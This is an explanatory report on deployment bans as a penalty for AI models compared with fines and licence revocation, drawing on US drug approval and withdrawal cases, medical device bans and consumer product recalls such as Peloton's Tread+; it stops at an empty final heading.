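# Deployment bans as an enforcement penalty for AI systems, compared with fines and licence revocation

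## What a deployment ban is, and how it differs from a fine and a revoked licence

A deployment ban is a binding order that forbids a developer to release a particular AI model or system, or forbids anyone to keep offering or using it. Along with fines and licence revocation, it is one of the three main penalties a regulator might use when a model breaches a safety requirement. Suppose a developer releases a new model without running a safety test that the law requires. If the regulator fines the developer, the model stays online. If the regulator revokes the developer's licence to operate, everything the developer sells goes offline, including older models that passed their tests. If the regulator bans the untested model, only that model goes offline.

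Very little AI law provides for such a ban. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. No American instrument written for AI authorises anyone to halt a running system, and when the US government acted against two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, it used an export-control order. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the public AI safety or evaluation institutes it covered, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, had enforcement powers. Most of the practical experience with stop orders therefore comes from medicines, cars and aircraft, and much of the theory comes from writing on regulation that predates today's AI models by decades.

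### What each sanction acts on

A fine, which US statutes usually call a civil penalty, is a sum the developer must pay the state for a breach. It does not stop the developer from operating or the model from being used.

Licence revocation permanently removes a permission that a firm or product needs in order to operate. If developers need no licence to release a model, the regulator has nothing to revoke, whereas a ban needs only a law that lets some authority forbid the product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction in an early proposal for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the paper, an authority can revoke a licence where market access depends on one, but it can also bar people from activities that require no authorisation. The paper's example is the US Securities and Exchange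 Commission, which can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company although nobody needs a licence to be a director.

Revoking a licence can have the same effect as a deployment ban, because a legislature can license either a firm or a specific activity. Unlike a banking licence, which covers the whole bank, a drug approval covers one drug, so revoking it takes that drug off the market but leaves the manufacturer in business. If a country required a separate licence for each frontier model, revoking one would in effect ban that model's deployment.

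Bans themselves come in several forms, which differ in timing and in how far they reach.

| Form of ban | What the order does | Copies already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Release block | Stops the model before it reaches the public | The public has none |
| Suspension | Takes the model off the market for a time, often until the developer fixes a fault | Usually stay in use |
| Withdrawal | Ends supply from now on | Stay in use |
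| Recall | Ends supply and also requires return, repair or disabling | Are the target of the order |
| Ban on one use | Forbids a stated purpose, such as screening job applicants, and allows the rest | Stay in use for other purposes |

"Suspension" also commonly means putting a licence on hold, and the two meanings are easy to confuse when a regulator suspends a permit to get one product off the road.

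A deployment ban can be a single order against one model, or it can follow from a standing rule that nobody may sell a product until an authority has approved it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a pre-market approval rule of this kind for frontier models, which it calls a release gate. Regulators would review independent tests and decide whether to authorise deployment. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before the developer asked again.

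### Hosted models and open-weight models

How much a ban achieves depends heavily on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, so people can use it without receiving a copy of its weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download.

Withdrawing a hosted model is nearly the same as recalling it, because the developer can switch it off for every user at once. Withdrawing an open-weight model stops the developer's own distribution but leaves copies on other people's machines. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Anderljung and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta let researchers apply for the weights instead of publishing them openly, but within a week users had posted them on several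 websites, against the terms of access.

Fines and licence revocations are no more effective than a ban against copies outside the developer's control, since both reach only the developer. Blocking a model's release is the only form of ban that works about as well for open-weight models as for hosted ones, provided that nobody has already leaked or stolen the weights. However, Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers often test models with outside workers and use them internally before any wide release, and an order that forbids only the release still allows those uses.

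### Punishing a breach and preventing harm

A fine punishes a past violation, so a developer that skipped a required test owes the money even if it runs the test the next day and finds nothing wrong. A preventive order is based on what the model may do next, so it is no longer justified once the danger has passed.

A single ban can be both preventive and punitive. If a regulator takes an untested model offline until the developer has run the test, the ban is preventive, but another six months added to penalise the developer would be punishment, even though users would notice no difference. Some proposed bans seem purely punitive. *Position* (2025), a proposal to make frontier developers release small companion versions of their models, includes a temporary suspension of *future* releases among its penalties. This would stop a developer from releasing a model in which nobody has yet found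 a fault, because of what the developer failed to do with an earlier one.

Whether a sanction is labelled a punishment matters because the law usually requires more proof and more procedure before the state can punish. Britain's *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008* is a clear example, though it is not about AI. It allows ministers to give regulators in many fields a common set of sanctions. Before imposing a fine under these powers, a regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the firm committed an offence. It must also send notice of the proposed fine and, where it sets the amount itself, allow at least 28 days for objections.

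To issue a stop notice, which forbids an activity until the firm has taken specified steps, the regulator needs only a reasonable belief that the activity is causing serious harm or presents a significant risk of it, and that it involves or is likely to involve an offence. The harm must be to human health, the environment or consumers' finances. The regulator can issue the notice without advance warning and before the activity has begun. Because the notice is a precaution, the firm gets certain protections. The required steps must reduce the harm or risk. The notice ends when the regulator certifies that the firm has taken them, and the regulator must decide within 14 days of the firm's application. The firm can appeal, and any stop notice scheme must include some provision for compensating losses. A firm that ignores the notice commits a crime, with up to two years in prison for the worst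 cases.

Under rules like these, a regulator could stop the untested model as soon as it reasonably believed the model was dangerous, even if a year later it still could not prove its case for a fine.

In American law, whether an order counts as a punishment also affects the procedure an agency must follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission may not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings, because the defendant has a right to a jury. Under the Court's June 2026 ruling in the AT&T case, an agency may still assess a penalty without a jury as long as the duty to pay arises only after a fresh jury trial, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). An agency that wants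 to act quickly therefore has a reason to describe its order as preventive, and the firm subject to the order has a reason to argue that it is a punishment.

### When a fine deters

In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, the economist Gary Becker (1992) traces the modern theory of deterrence to a parking problem. When he was late for a student's examination at Columbia University, he weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of a car park. He parked on the street and did not get a ticket.

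The same reasoning gives the basic condition for a fine. Let G be what the developer gains from the breach, F the fine, and p the probability that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and collects. The fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

p × F > G.

The gain can be a saving as well as a profit. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, count the saving from skipping a precaution, and the developer in the example skipped one.

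A hypothetical example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the test would have delayed the release and cost the developer $40 million, mostly in lost sales. The regulator detects and proves one such breach in five, and the largest fine the law allows is $100 million. The expected fine is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million. That is half of what the developer saves by skipping the test, so skipping it is still profitable. To deter the developer, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or the regulator would have to prove more than two breaches in five.

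How high p can go depends partly on how the legislature writes the duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observes that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles. It is much easier for a regulator to show that a developer never ran a named test than to show that a model was not "safe and secure". Yet the paper recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. If this is right, fines may be weakest in the early years of regulation.

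There is also a limit to how far fines can be raised. Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, describes what the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap. If an illegal scheme earns $10 million on average and the authorities prove one case in a hundred, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it, which may bankrupt the firm and leave its workers unemployed. Coffee proposed an equity fine, in which the firm issues new shares to a compensation fund, say one for every hundred in existence, so that the owners lose value but the firm keeps its cash. Braithwaite reported that Australian officials had taken the idea seriously but business opposition had stalled it. Very large harms raise a similar problem, even when enforcement is certain. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the ideal fine then equals the harm done, but no fine can exceed what the offender owns. A developer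 whose model could do more damage than the whole company is worth therefore faces too weak a deterrent, however high the legislature sets the fine.

A ban adds to the fine the profit the developer loses while the model is offline, L, so the condition becomes p × (F + L) > G. In the example, L would have to exceed $100 million. If the developer can run the missing test in a week and loses only $10 million during the ban, the expected penalty rises from $20 million to $22 million, and skipping the test is still profitable. A short ban can therefore be a good precaution even if it does little to deter developers. Pre-market approval instead reduces G to zero, because a developer that cannot release the model without the test gains nothing by skipping it.

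### Incapacitation, and who bears the cost

Deterrence works only on firms that weigh the consequences of breaking the law, and Braithwaite thought incompetence was a more common cause of non-compliance than calculation. Other firms resist the law out of stubbornness, whatever the penalty. In these cases regulators need incapacitation, which removes the offender's ability to do the harm. Braithwaite gives the example of a drug dealer who keeps running the business from a prison cell. The sentence may hurt the dealer, but it doesn't incapacitate him. Similarly, a fine doesn't incapacitate a developer that pays it and keeps serving an untested model. A ban on a hosted model removes the means of harm, whatever the developer's motives.

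A ban also takes a model away from customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital or a small software firm that built its product on the model. Braithwaite met this problem in nursing homes. Revoking a bad home's licence is the strongest way to stop it from doing more harm, but the residents then have to move, which can damage their health. He preferred to have the state appoint an administrator, or to press the owner to sell the home as a going concern. The equivalent for a model is not obvious, but a suspension with clear conditions for return, or a ban on only the dangerous use, probably comes closest. Stopping abruptly can also be dangerous in itself. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent.

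Fines also have spillovers, since a firm may cut jobs to pay them, but users keep the product. Revoking a firm-wide licence generally has the worst spillovers, because it also removes products that nobody has complained about.

### The enforcement ladder

These drawbacks are one reason why regulators usually start with something milder. The standard account is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls arguably the most influential recent model of how to enforce regulation. The regulator starts with persuasion and, only if that fails, escalates through warning letters, fines and prosecution to a shutdown or suspended licence, and finally to permanent revocation. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, stresses that the severest penalties have much of their effect without being used, because firms cooperate more readily when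 they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. The argument is also a reason not to give a regulator a ban as its only penalty, since using something so drastic against ordinary breaches would be politically impossible and firms would know it.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues set out a similar range of measures for frontier AI, from voluntary certification, through public naming of offenders and fines, to denial of market access and revoked licences for particularly egregious cases. They had in mind something like a company that repeatedly released models that seriously helped cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars of damage and ignored the regulator's explicit instructions.

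Escalating penalties step by step assumes that the regulator has time for each step and will deal with the same firm again. That holds for a developer that files its paperwork late. Escalation is poorly suited to a model whose weights could be on several websites within a week, because a ban may no longer work by the time the regulator has tried a warning letter. Under the British stop notice, by contrast, the regulator may go straight to a prohibition if the risk is serious enough, however well the firm has behaved until then.

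## Drug law: approval, clinical holds and the withdrawal of medicines

In the United States, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, so the regulator does not have to find a dangerous drug on the market before it can act. Congress adopted this rule after more than 100 people died from a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, that the S.E. Massengill company sold in 1937. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models in a similar way, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the medicine. From 1938 manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962,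 after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also made them show that the drug works.

### No sale without approval

The drug-approval section of the U.S. Code (2020) forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The manufacturer must submit full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA must refuse the application if the safety tests were inadequate, showed that the drug is unsafe, or failed to show that it is safe. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the label claims. The statute defines substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials, by qualified experts. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

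Missing evidence and delay therefore count against the manufacturer. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the manufacturer a hearing, unless they agree to a longer period. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

### Clinical holds

Manufacturers need human trials to win approval, so the statute exempts drugs under trial from the rule against unapproved drugs. The default is reversed for trials, since the company running one, known as the sponsor, may begin 30 days after sending the FDA its plan unless the FDA objects.

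The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a guide to the rules for investigational new drugs, sets out the grounds. In phase 1, when a drug first goes into people, the agency can impose a hold if:

- volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators are not qualified;
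- the brochure written for the investigators is misleading or incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

The FDA can also stop a trial that wrongly excludes men or women who could have children. In phases 2 and 3, it can stop a trial because its design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. One of the agency's examples of a faulty plan is dosing every volunteer at the same time with a product likely to cause unpredictable acute reactions.

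Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a clinical hold. It can give the order by telephone, with a written explanation to follow within 30 days. Under the FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018), the decision belongs to the director of the division reviewing the drug, well below the head of the agency. During a hold, the sponsor cannot recruit new participants, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug, though the FDA can let them continue for their own safety. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor must answer every deficiency the FDA has listed. The FDA then has 30 days to decide, and the trial stays stopped until it agrees. A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong can go to the agency's ombudsman and use a dispute procedure.

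A clinical hold thus covers the small-scale use before release, which an order against an AI model's release alone would miss.

### Withdrawing an approval

Once a drug is on the market, stopping it takes much longer. The FDA must give the manufacturer notice and the opportunity for a hearing before it withdraws an approval. It can withdraw the approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe or that there is too little evidence it works. It does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The FDA can also withdraw an approval because the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or because the manufacturer repeatedly or deliberately failed to keep required records. Withdrawal on these last two grounds looks more like a punishment than a precaution.

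The manufacturer has 60 days to appeal to a federal court, but the appeal does not put the drug back on the market unless the court orders it. The FDA must restore the approval if the facts later require it.

If the health secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The U.S. Code forbids the secretary to delegate this power, so only a cabinet member can stop sales before a hearing, whereas a division director can stop a trial by telephone.

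The secretary first used the power in 1977, against phenformin, a pill for adult-onset diabetes. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. Norway and Canada had already ended its sale, and in October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended that the United States do the same. On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the secretary to act. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal procedure two weeks later, with hearings due in October. The secretary suspended the approvals on 25 July without waiting for the hearings.

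The argument for not waiting was based on the FDA drug bureau's estimate that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 patients a month. The ordinary procedure could take another 6 to 12 months, during which 10 to 700 people might die. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, so the secretary acted on a very uncertain estimate of the harm.

Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the order. They argued that an emergency power needs a crisis, and that much of the data had long been available. Judge Corcoran refused in *Memorandum and Order*. In his view, a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure can finish. He accepted that respectable scientists disagreed about phenformin, but did not think this made the secretary's decision arbitrary. He was most troubled by the loss to patients who depended on the drug, but concluded that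 the possible deaths outweighed it.

Even this emergency order allowed 90 days for sales to wind down so that patients could move to other treatments. It also provided for a limited supply to the few people for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. On the FDA's estimates, 12 to 180 people could have died in those 90 days if every patient had kept taking phenformin throughout. Patients presumably began switching earlier, but the figure gives some idea of how many people can die during an orderly withdrawal.

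### Makena

The FDA's case against Makena was that the drug did not work, so the agency had no emergency to invoke. Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. On 3 February 2011 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market on early evidence, provided that the manufacturer later confirms the benefit. The early evidence was a trial in which fewer women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to test this.

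The confirmatory trial enrolled more than 1,700 women, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which then owned Makena, published the main results on 8 March 2019, according to the references in Pharmacy Times' *FDA Advisory Board Votes to Recommend Withdrawing Progesterone Therapy for Preterm Birth*. RAPS (2020), a trade publication for regulatory specialists, reported that 11% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 12% on a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and the babies' health was virtually the same in both groups. *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Makena had by then brought in more than $1 billion in sales.

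The FDA took another four years to remove the drug. An advisory committee voted nine to seven for withdrawal on 29 October 2019, according to BioSpace's *Based on Failed Confirmatory Trial, FDA Adcom Recommends Pulling AMAG’s Makena*. The FDA's drug centre did not formally propose withdrawal until 5 October 2020. AMAG requested a hearing, and Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and took over the case.

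According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report*, the FDA granted the hearing on 18 August 2021, ten months after the request. The parties then argued for more than a year over documents, the questions for a new advisory committee and who should sit on it. The hearing took three days, from 17 to 19 October 2022.

Covis conceded that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that its participants had been at lower risk than the American women in the first trial. The FDA's scientists replied that they had looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none. The committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a clinical benefit, and 14 to 1 for withdrawal (BioSpace, *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis’ Makena from the Market*). In March 2023 Covis announced that it was voluntarily taking Makena off the market (Contemporary Pediatrics, *FDA officially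 withdraws approval of Makena*). The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), two and a half years after the proposal and more than four years after the failed trial.

The order also ended the approvals of eight generic versions. It stopped distribution at once but did not recall injections already sent to pharmacies and clinics. When the FDA announced the decision, it acknowledged this remaining supply and advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider.

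A fine would have been little use here, because there was no obvious breach. The company had completed the trial the FDA required and announced the bad result. Withdrawal was the only sanction that fitted, but the right to a contested hearing let the drug's owner keep selling it during most of the dispute. Congress changed the withdrawal procedure for accelerated approvals in December 2022, but Witten notes that the changes did not apply to cases already under way.

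### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx left the market much faster and without an order. The FDA had approved it in May 1999. In September 2004 a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps found that patients who took it for more than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo. Merck ended sales worldwide on 30 September, about a week after learning of the result.

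Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx looks less prompt when measured from 2000, when a published trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA had the label changed in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale for two more years, with worldwide sales of about $2.5 billion in 2003.

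In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits brought by people who had heart attacks or strokes after taking Vioxx, or by their families. In November 2011 the US Justice Department announced that Merck would pay a further $950 million to resolve criminal and civil claims over its marketing of the drug. About $322 million of this was a criminal fine for promoting Vioxx as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

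The full $950 million was less than five months of sales at the 2003 rate, and it came seven years after the last sale. The private lawsuits cost Merck five times as much. The prospect of such claims was probably a stronger reason to stop selling quickly than any fine, since each month of sales after the 2004 result would have added plaintiffs with a very strong case. Makena's owners faced no comparable risk of lawsuits, because it is hard to sue over a drug that merely fails to help.

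### Banning a device for one use

An AI model can do thousands of things, which raises the question of whether a regulator can ban one harmful use and allow the rest. Drug withdrawals mostly don't raise this question, but the FDA spent years litigating it over a medical device.

Under a separate statute for medical devices, the FDA can ban the manufacture, distribution and sale of a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury that relabelling cannot correct. FDA's *Medical Device Bans* says the agency very rarely uses this power. The FDA had banned only prosthetic hair fibres, in 1983, and powdered gloves, in 2016, before it moved to ban electrical stimulation devices.

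In March 2020 the FDA banned the use of electric shock devices to stop people from injuring themselves or attacking others, but left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as treating tobacco addiction. Only one institution in the country, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, used the devices for the banned purpose. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports an FDA estimate that about 50 people there had treatment plans that included the devices or might include them.

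The center and the families of some patients sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court struck the ban down. The majority opinion, by Sentelle (2021), in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, relied on another provision of the same act, which stops the FDA from limiting a health practitioner's authority to use a "legally marketed device" for any condition. Because a device banned for one use is still legally marketed for its other uses, practitioners may use it for any purpose, including the banned one. The FDA objected that it would be peculiar if it could ban a device completely but not partly. Sentelle answered that a greater power does not always include the lesser one, particularly when another law restricts the lesser power. RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA’s ban of electric shock* reported that Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented in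 favour of targeted bans.

In December 2021 the court refused to reconsider the case. Congress then amended the law in 2022 so that the FDA can ban a device for one or more intended uses, and the FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported in May that the agency expected to issue the final rule that month. The FDA had not issued it by the end of the month, more than ten years after the first proposal.

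A legislature that gives a regulator power to ban "a model" could create the same gap. Suppose a general-purpose model is useful for most work but dangerously unreliable at screening patients. If the statute doesn't clearly allow a ban on one use, the regulator may have to choose between banning the model entirely and allowing the screening to continue. The legislature would also need to decide whether the ban binds the developer, the hospital that uses the model, or both. The American court found the shock ban unlawful because it limited what practitioners could do with a product they could still legally obtain.

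### Errors in both directions

An approval system can let in a bad drug or keep out a good one. Vioxx is the best-known recent example of a harmful approval. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Makena's approval did a different kind of harm, through 12 years of weekly injections that cost money and probably did nothing for the women who took them.

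The harm from delay is harder to measure, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Some of the best evidence comes from the FDA's faster reviews after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge manufacturers fees that paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis of the fees, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in the period and later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost no more than about 56,000 years. This is good evidence for faster review but little evidence about abolishing it, since all of those drugs still had to pass review.

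How strict the FDA should be also depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. Trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper puts the best chance at about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose. For prostate cancer it is below 2%, which makes the usual standard slightly too lenient.

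Calculations like these require figures for how many people are ill, how many the drug helps and how many it hurts. A regulator assessing a frontier model would have no such figures for the worst harms, which have mostly not happened yet, and only rough figures for the benefits of releasing the model sooner.

### Licensing AI models like drugs

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval system for AI models trained with computing power above a high threshold. Its details come more from aircraft certification than from drug approval, but the basic rule is the same. A developer would need authorisation before training begins, based on its plans, its forecast of the model's abilities and its security. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator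 would issue a card stating the conditions for deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards. The proposal lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, among the public supporters of approval regulation.

Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, argue for a similar power on simpler grounds. They contend that assessing an AI system has no real consequence unless the result can be a "no go", and that AI safety institutes should be prepared to prohibit unsafe systems. They cite the FDA as a precedent, writing that it routinely bans products and devices. This is wrong for devices, since the agency has banned only three in about forty years. The approval rule is the stronger precedent, because it keeps products off the market without the FDA having to ban them.

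Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if governments copied it in a simple form. They say that the product is hard to define, that its harms are deeply uncertain, that many different actors are involved in building and deploying a model, and that the risks can spread beyond the user. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of its risk and can consent to it, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model has not consented.

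The lack of a trial endpoint may be the most serious of these difficulties. Makena's confirmatory trial could fail because it measured specific outcomes, such as how many women gave birth before 35 weeks. Whether an AI model is safe is too broad a question to test in this way. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges. It proposes breaking safety down into separate requirements, each with its own test, as aviation regulators do. A regulator could, for instance, test whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and have experts try to get round its safeguards. The regulator would then have clear grounds for refusing approval to a model that failed, but a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought of.

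Drug trials have a milder version of this weakness. At the death rates the FDA estimated for phenformin, between 0.2 and 3.4 deaths from lactic acidosis would be expected in a one-year trial with 1,700 patients, which a trial could easily miss. Makena's first trial met its endpoint, but the drug turned out not to work. The FDA compensates by monitoring drugs after approval, and a regulator of AI models would have to do the same.

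Models also change after release, whereas an approved drug has a fixed composition. A developer can quickly retrain a hosted model, and customers can connect it to new tools or train it further. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but without any further review, the model in use could soon differ greatly from the one approved. Drug law partly handles this with supplements, which are applications to change an approved product without starting again. An AI regulator could similarly require new tests only when a change makes the model markedly more capable or weakens a safeguard. Someone would still have to decide which changes meet that standard, and developers would have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

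Unlike drugs, copies of a model's weights don't expire. The FDA could leave Makena's remaining stock alone because clinics would use it up or throw it away. This difference weakens the comparison with withdrawals but strengthens the case for approval before release. *Certified Safe* places its first checkpoint before training because thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer never releases the model. The developer can also use an unapproved model internally, which the proposal lists among its enforcement problems.

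Requiring approval would also delay deployment. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's review of a finished application at 6 to 10 months, by which time a frontier developer may have a successor model ready. The paper argues that only a few models would cross the threshold, because training one is so expensive, and that the government should try to reduce delays before it adopts the system.

Drug law's rule for trials also offers a faster design. A developer could notify the regulator and release the model 30 days later unless the regulator objected. Most models would be delayed by a month at most. But the regulator would have to find any fault within those 30 days, and could not rely on the rule that missing evidence counts against the applicant.

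## Product recalls: consumer goods and cars already sold

When the FDA withdrew Makena, it could let clinics use up the remaining injections. A defective treadmill or car can stay in use for ten years or more, so product safety law also has to deal with goods that people already own. In a recall, the maker usually offers owners a repair, a replacement or a refund. Makers and regulators negotiate most American recalls, and the regulator orders one only if negotiations fail.

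### How American recalls work

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of kinds of goods, from toys to off-road vehicles, and had a staff of about 540 in 2020. Most of these goods need no approval before sale, but a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury must tell the CPSC immediately.

If CPSC staff make a preliminary finding that a product is hazardous, they negotiate a recall plan with the company. For goods with a mandatory safety standard, they can measure the product against the standard. For other goods, they have to build a case that the product is defective and that the defect is dangerous. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the preliminary finding alone took more than three months in 78 of 131 defect cases between 2016 and 2019. Companies willing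 to recall a product quickly can avoid the finding through the Fast Track programme, which the CPSC started in 1995.

If a company refuses to cooperate, the CPSC can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. GAO counted six attempts to compel a recall since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product stays on sale in the meantime unless the CPSC takes separate legal action, such as asking a court for an injunction.

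Agreeing to a recall with the CPSC does have one binding consequence, because federal law then forbids anyone to sell the product, just as it does after a compulsory recall. The CPSC therefore gets a ban on sales without having to prove its case at a hearing.

The Consumer Product Safety Act has a faster route for products that present an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury. The CPSC can go straight to a federal court, which can order a recall or have the goods seized. The agency must still persuade a judge, whereas the health secretary suspended phenformin's approval without going to court. The CPSC obtained nine injunctions of all kinds from 2016 through 2019 and sought no seizures.

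The CPSC can also ban a whole type of product by rule if no feasible safety standard would protect the public. In 1977 it banned large refuse bins that could tip over onto children. Such a rule binds every manufacturer but is slow to make. Since 1981 the CPSC has had to analyse the costs and benefits, explain why it rejected the alternatives and show that it chose the least burdensome rule that would work. GAO found that none of the 35 mandatory standards the agency completed between 2016 and 2020 had gone through this procedure.

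Publicity is often the quickest tool against a company that won't cooperate. The CPSC can warn the public on its own, although it normally has to give the company 15 days to comment on the warning's accuracy. It issued only two such warnings between 2010 and October 2019, then four in the following year. One of the four commissioners told GAO that the agency could misuse warnings to embarrass companies or gain leverage in negotiations. Much of a warning's value is the leverage it gives the agency, as in the Peloton case a few months later.

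### Peloton's Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ was a home treadmill that cost about $4,300. From December 2018, Peloton received reports that the machine was pulling people, pets and objects under its rear end. By the time Peloton reported the problem to the CPSC in March 2021, it had more than 150 such reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023), the CPSC alleged that Peloton had evaluated a possible design change years earlier, and had moved a warning label to the rear of the machine, where the accidents were happening.

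The CPSC wanted Peloton to recall its Tread+ treadmill in April 2021, but Peloton refused, according to American Spa, a trade magazine. On 17 April the CPSC issued its own warning. It advised owners with children or small pets at home to stop using the treadmill immediately, AppleInsider reported. Peloton publicly disputed the warning, but 18 days later, on 5 May, it and the CPSC jointly announced a recall of about 125,000 machines with a full refund. Kids In Danger's *Peloton Fined $19 Million After Child Death from Tread+* (2023) attributes the recall to the public outcry after the warning. A contested hearing would probably have taken more than a year, with the treadmill still on sale unless a court stopped it.

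On 5 January 2023, 20 months after the recall, Peloton agreed to pay a fine of $19,065,000, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). The settlement covered charges that Peloton had knowingly failed to report the defect immediately and had distributed 38 of the recalled treadmills after the recall. According to a statement published by the CPSC, the second charge allowed the fine to exceed the legal maximum for a single violation. Peloton also had to maintain a stronger compliance programme and report on it every year for five years.

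Peloton was fined for reporting late and for selling recalled machines, not for having sold a dangerous treadmill. The fine was meant to make companies report defects sooner so that future recalls can start sooner. It could not remove treadmills from people's homes as the recall did, but the recall did not penalise Peloton for withholding the reports for two years.

The recall still cost Peloton far more than the fine. The company told investors in May 2021 that its treadmill recalls would reduce revenue by about $165 million in that quarter alone. The fine was less than 4% of what 125,000 treadmills would have brought in at $4,300 each. A fine of this size may not be a strong reason to report early for a company that expects to pay for a recall anyway, since it can keep selling the product while it delays. The CPSC has since charged another treadmill maker with late reporting, and that company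 agreed to pay a similar sum, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

### How many owners respond

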